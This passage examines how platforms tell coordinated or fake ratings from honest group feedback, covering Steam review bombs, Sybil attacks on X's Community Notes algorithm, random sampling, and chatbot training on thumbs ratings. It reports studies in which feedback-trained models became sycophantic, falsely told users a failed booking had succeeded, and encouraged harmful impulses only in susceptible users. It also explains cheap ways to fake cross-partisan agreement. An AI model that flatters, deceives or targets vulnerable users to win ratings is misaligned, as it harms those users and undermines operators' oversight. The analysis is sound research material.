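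Measures of coordination, such as SynchroTrap's similarity scores, mainly help determine whether accounts are acting independently. Activists and organised fans can therefore score as highly as a paid campaign. Suppose an operator sees 1,000 surges a year, 20 of them dishonest, and its detector catches 90% of dishonest surges but also flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag 18 dishonest surges and 49 honest ones, and the honest groups most likely to be flagged would be those that had organised openly.

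### CNN's app and Steam's review bombs

App and game stores have dealt with organised ratings for years. Bursztein reports that in 2017 a group of users of the anonymous forum 4chan tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. The account does not establish how many people took part. Even if each rating came from a different person who sincerely disliked CNN, the ratings would have been poor evidence about whether the app worked well. Bursztein advises operators to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising anyone.

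Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, has a detailed public rule for this problem. It defines a review bomb as a large number of reviews in a short time that aim to lower a game's score. Since March 2019 it has excluded "off-topic" review bombs, meaning those about something it considers unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the company's explanation of how this works:

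1. Software looks for unusual review activity on every game, without trying to work out the cause.
2. Valve employees investigate.
3. If they find an off-topic review bomb, they mark its dates and tell the game's developer.
4. Steam leaves all reviews from those dates out of the score, but people can still read them. Customers can also change a setting to include them in the scores they see.

When Valve ran the software on Steam's whole history, it found many reasons for unusual activity, and only a few cases were off-topic review bombs. This suggests that a surge alone is a poor sign of manipulation. Valve's method also doesn't depend on proving that accounts are fake. According to *User Reviews*, Valve's guidance for developers, a review counts towards the score only if its author bought the game on Steam and has played it. A thousand false reviews of a $20 game would therefore require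 $20,000 in purchases.

One objection to the rule is that honest reviews from the marked dates don't count either, because Valve considers it infeasible to read every review. Valve replies that review bombs tend to be brief, so the score should stay accurate without those reviews. A writer at The Next Web (2019), who had just argued that customers could use review bombs for good, also saw several problems with the new rule.

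The hardest objection is that Valve's definition of "off-topic" keeps a minority's sincere complaints from affecting the review score because most customers don't share them. After what it called long debates, Valve classed complaints about copy-protection software and licence terms as off-topic because, it said, the general Steam player cares less about them. Valve added that people who do care often research a game before buying and can still read the reviews. But its guidance also describes reviews about a developer's business practices as valid feedback, which is hard to reconcile with excluding complaints about licence terms.

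A surge of positive Steam reviews for *Assassin's Creed Unity* in 2019 was harder still to classify. It came after the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, which the game models in detail. The publisher, Ubisoft, had donated $500,000 for repairs and given the game away on its own store. Game Developer's *Valve wasn't 'really sure what to do' following Assassin's Creed Unity* reports that the number of players rose too, a pattern that Valve associated with a sale or an update.

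Valve said it wasn't sure whether Assassin's Creed Unity had become more valuable because it contained the best virtual copy of the undamaged Notre-Dame, or whether players were just rewarding Ubisoft for its donation. It left the score alone, and removing the reviews would have lowered it by only 1.3%. The player numbers were helpful evidence from outside the reviews, but Valve couldn't tell from them what the reviewers meant.

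Groups of real people can also use ratings to fight each other. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, examined the review bombing of the video game *The Last of Us Part II*. They found that ideological ratings prompted a grassroots "counter-bombing" by people trying to offset them, and concluded that political disinformation did not adequately explain the episode. In such a case, an operator that removed only the negative side's ratings would leave the score too high.

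Honest ratings can shift a good deal without a campaign. *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) compares Steam reviews from before and after a change in how the store prompts players for them. The share of positive reviews was 81.0% between January 2017 and September 2019 and 91.4% between December 2019 and January 2021. Other things changed as well, but an operator using the earlier figure as its baseline could have mistaken the later reviews for a large positive campaign.

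### Community Notes and agreement across divides

Bridging rules reward approval from people who usually disagree, which is meant to stop a group with a single viewpoint from winning on numbers alone. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where contributors write short notes to correct misleading posts and other contributors rate them. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems.

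X's algorithm treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its prediction of user u's rating of note n as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. The numbers f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the user and the note, which on X usually correspond to political leaning. If both have the same sign, the algorithm predicts that the user will like the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own quality score, and X normally publishes a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

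The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on quality scores is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.15 versus 0.03), so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint when it can. The table shows a simplified calculation that sets μ to 0.17 and assumes users of average generosity whose viewpoints are already fixed.

| Who rated the note | Quality score |
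|---|---|
| Only users at −0.5, all "helpful" | 0.35 |
| 90% at −0.5, all "helpful"; 10% at +0.5, all "not helpful" | 0.32 |
| Half at −0.5 and half at +0.5, all "helpful" | 0.72 |
| Only users at −0.2, all "helpful" | 0.61 |

In this version the score depends on the mix of raters, not their number, so a thousand more supporters at −0.5 would not get the note published. But moderates who are all on the same side could get it published, because the algorithm places them near the middle. To guard against this, X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side before it publishes a note.

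### Posing as both sides

The algorithm estimates an account's viewpoint only from how it has rated other notes, so one group can pretend to be several. Some of its accounts rate like people on the left and others like people on the right, and then all of them approve the same note. The algorithm counts this as agreement between left and right.

Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's Community Notes team, tested this in simulation using X's public data. They created 100 accounts with assigned viewpoints and had each rate 100 existing notes. The accounts ended up between about −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push recent notes above the publication threshold. For up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten extra ratings were enough.

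The 10.7% figure assumes attackers can take any viewpoint from −1 to 1. It falls to 7.0% if they are limited to the range the simulated accounts reached. So few ratings could not rescue any note that had scored below −0.05.

Selvam and colleagues estimate that promoting one note costs about $30.50, almost all of it for ten accounts with verified phone numbers. The estimate leaves out several of X's safeguards. X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A group that wanted to promote many notes would therefore need more accounts or more careful behaviour. A published note also attracts new ratings, which may cause it to lose its published status.

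They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings, ordered by the raters' viewpoints, and uses the line's height at the centre as the score. If everyone at −0.5 has approved of a note and someone at −1 then rejects it, the line slopes up more steeply towards the centre, so the score rises.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu et al., 2025) examines groups of raters who try to keep good notes from appearing. It reports the results of running X's algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. A group making up 5–20% of all raters could suppress almost all helpful notes with a particular leaning, while notes with the opposite leaning were largely unaffected. The percentage needed depended on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they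 chose to rate. X filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, but the filter failed once there were enough dishonest raters to change those verdicts.

The two studies describe attacks of very different sizes. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5–20% of them would be roughly 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. The group in Truong and colleagues' study was trying to control a whole category of notes. An attacker promoting one false claim only needs to affect a single note, and fewer than ten ratings can be enough if that note is already close to the threshold.

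Bridging also has drawbacks when nobody is cheating. In most of Truong and colleagues' simulations with honest raters, more than 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished. That figure was only 1.3% in a small test where every person rated every note, which suggests that missing ratings cause much of the problem. On X, 88% of notes were waiting for more ratings in January 2025. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that bridging also lacks a formal account of what it guarantees, so researchers must discover its properties by experiment.

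A more basic objection is that bridging penalises sincere minority views. Suppose blind users approve of answers that describe a chart in words, while sighted users find those answers long-winded. If the algorithm has learned to distinguish the two groups, it will treat the blind users' approval as the effect of a shared viewpoint and give it little weight. A true statement that one political side dislikes can score poorly for the same reason.

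Supporters of bridging can reply that it is meant for decisions that affect everybody, and that a chatbot can meet minority needs through personal settings. Such settings are a reasonable way to handle preferences like answer length, but not facts, which shouldn't vary with the user. Bridging would also be hard to apply to most chatbot feedback, because few users leave enough ratings to show whom they usually disagree with.

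### Asking people at random

X responded to Selvam and colleagues' attack by calculating a second score for each note, using only ratings that X itself requested from contributors. It holds back a note if the two scores differ too much, so it does not have to decide which accounts are genuine. An attacker can choose which notes to rate but not which accounts X will ask. If X asked only 1% of accounts about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000.

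A chatbot operator could do the same. Suppose 300 of its million accounts are Sybils. If they all volunteer ratings on a question that only 40 honest people have rated, they supply 88% of the feedback. If the operator instead asks 100,000 randomly chosen accounts, it reaches about 30 Sybils. Even if all 30 reply and only 1% of the honest users it asked do, the Sybils supply about 3% of the answers.

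Random sampling also treats organised fans fairly, because they can still express their preference but are included in proportion to their numbers. It is much less useful for obscure facts, since most people sampled would know nothing about a small company's earnings.

### When honest ratings are a bad target

An operator could remove every Sybil account and still train a worse model. For example, an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT more flattering, and OpenAI's account of it mentions no coordinated campaign. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

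Testing with users before release also failed to prevent the sycophancy. People in the trial seemed to like the new model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's immediate reaction, so a user may approve of praise for a bad business plan and regret following the plan a year later.

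In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using KTO and ratings from users simulated by other language models. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. In one scenario, a technical error stopped it from completing a booking, but it told the user the booking had gone through.

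In another experiment, only 2% of users rewarded a therapy chatbot for encouraging their harmful impulses. The model learned to recognise these users from notes about their character and encouraged those impulses, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between it and the original model. This resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person, although no attacker had planted it.

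The obvious remedies worked only partly. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to stop the harm, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This reduced the harm in some settings, but the booking assistant learned a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings. It began to talk users out of booking instead of lying about failed bookings.

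The users were simulated and the descriptions of their characters were made up, so a real chatbot might have less obvious clues to work with. Follow-up experiments, in which half the users were susceptible, suggested that a model could learn from subtler differences, though sometimes less reliably. The study also complicates the case for personal settings, because a chatbot that adapts to each user's tastes can also learn which users to flatter.

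### Facts, tastes and politics

Outside information is easiest to find when a question has a correct answer. If 300 accounts approve a false figure for a company's earnings, the operator can check it against the company's published financial statements without knowing whether the 300 are Sybils, fans or people who made an honest mistake. It can run security tests on code. Checking takes effort, so the operator could check only subjects with unusual ratings or serious consequences.

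Questions of taste have no such reference. If users want a chatbot to use fewer exclamation marks, the only relevant facts are how many of them want it and how strongly. The operator can survey a random sample of verified users, or offer both styles and let people choose. Offering both is similar to returning a short list of answers, as Charikar and colleagues do, except that each user picks their own.

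Political questions are harder because people also disagree about who should decide. A majority vote, a bridging rule and a panel of experts could each give a different answer about how a chatbot should discuss immigration, and verified data can't establish which procedure is right. An operator can check the factual claims in an answer, such as how many people entered a country last year. It has to choose a procedure for the rest, and it can at least publish that choice.

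### Who pays for mistakes

When an operator mistakes honest feedback for manipulation, the people who gave it lose their influence, and the fault they complained about remains. These mistakes probably do the most harm to groups with a reason to act together, such as disabled users, speakers of a less common language or workers who all use the same specialised tool. Steam customers can at least see that Valve has excluded a period of reviews, but chatbot users usually can't find out whether their ratings counted.

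When the operator accepts a faked opinion as genuine, the mistake harms everyone who receives the altered answer, most of whom never rated anything. It can also harm those outside the system, such as a business that loses customers because a chatbot now recommends its rival. Users may lose trust in the operator, but only if they discover the problem.

The right threshold depends on the size of these harms. Suppose wrongly ignoring the ratings would do harm H_i, and wrongly accepting them would do harm H_a. Ignoring them does less expected harm when the probability that they are manipulated is above

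$$p^* = \frac{H_i}{H_i + H_a}.$$

If the ratings favour a higher dose of a medicine, accepting a false claim might be 100 times as harmful as ignoring a true one. The operator should then refuse to train on those ratings if there is even a 1% chance of manipulation, at least until someone has checked the dose. If users are complaining that a new layout doesn't work with screen readers, ignoring a true complaint might be five times as harmful as making an unnecessary change. The operator should then act on the complaints unless it is more than 83% sure that they are false.

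Suspending accounts needs stronger evidence than excluding ratings, because a suspension harms particular people. An operator that is unsure whether a surge of ratings is genuine can leave it out of the next training run while it investigates, without punishing anyone who took part. If the ratings turn out to be genuine, the operator can add them to a later run, though users will have waited longer for the change they asked for.
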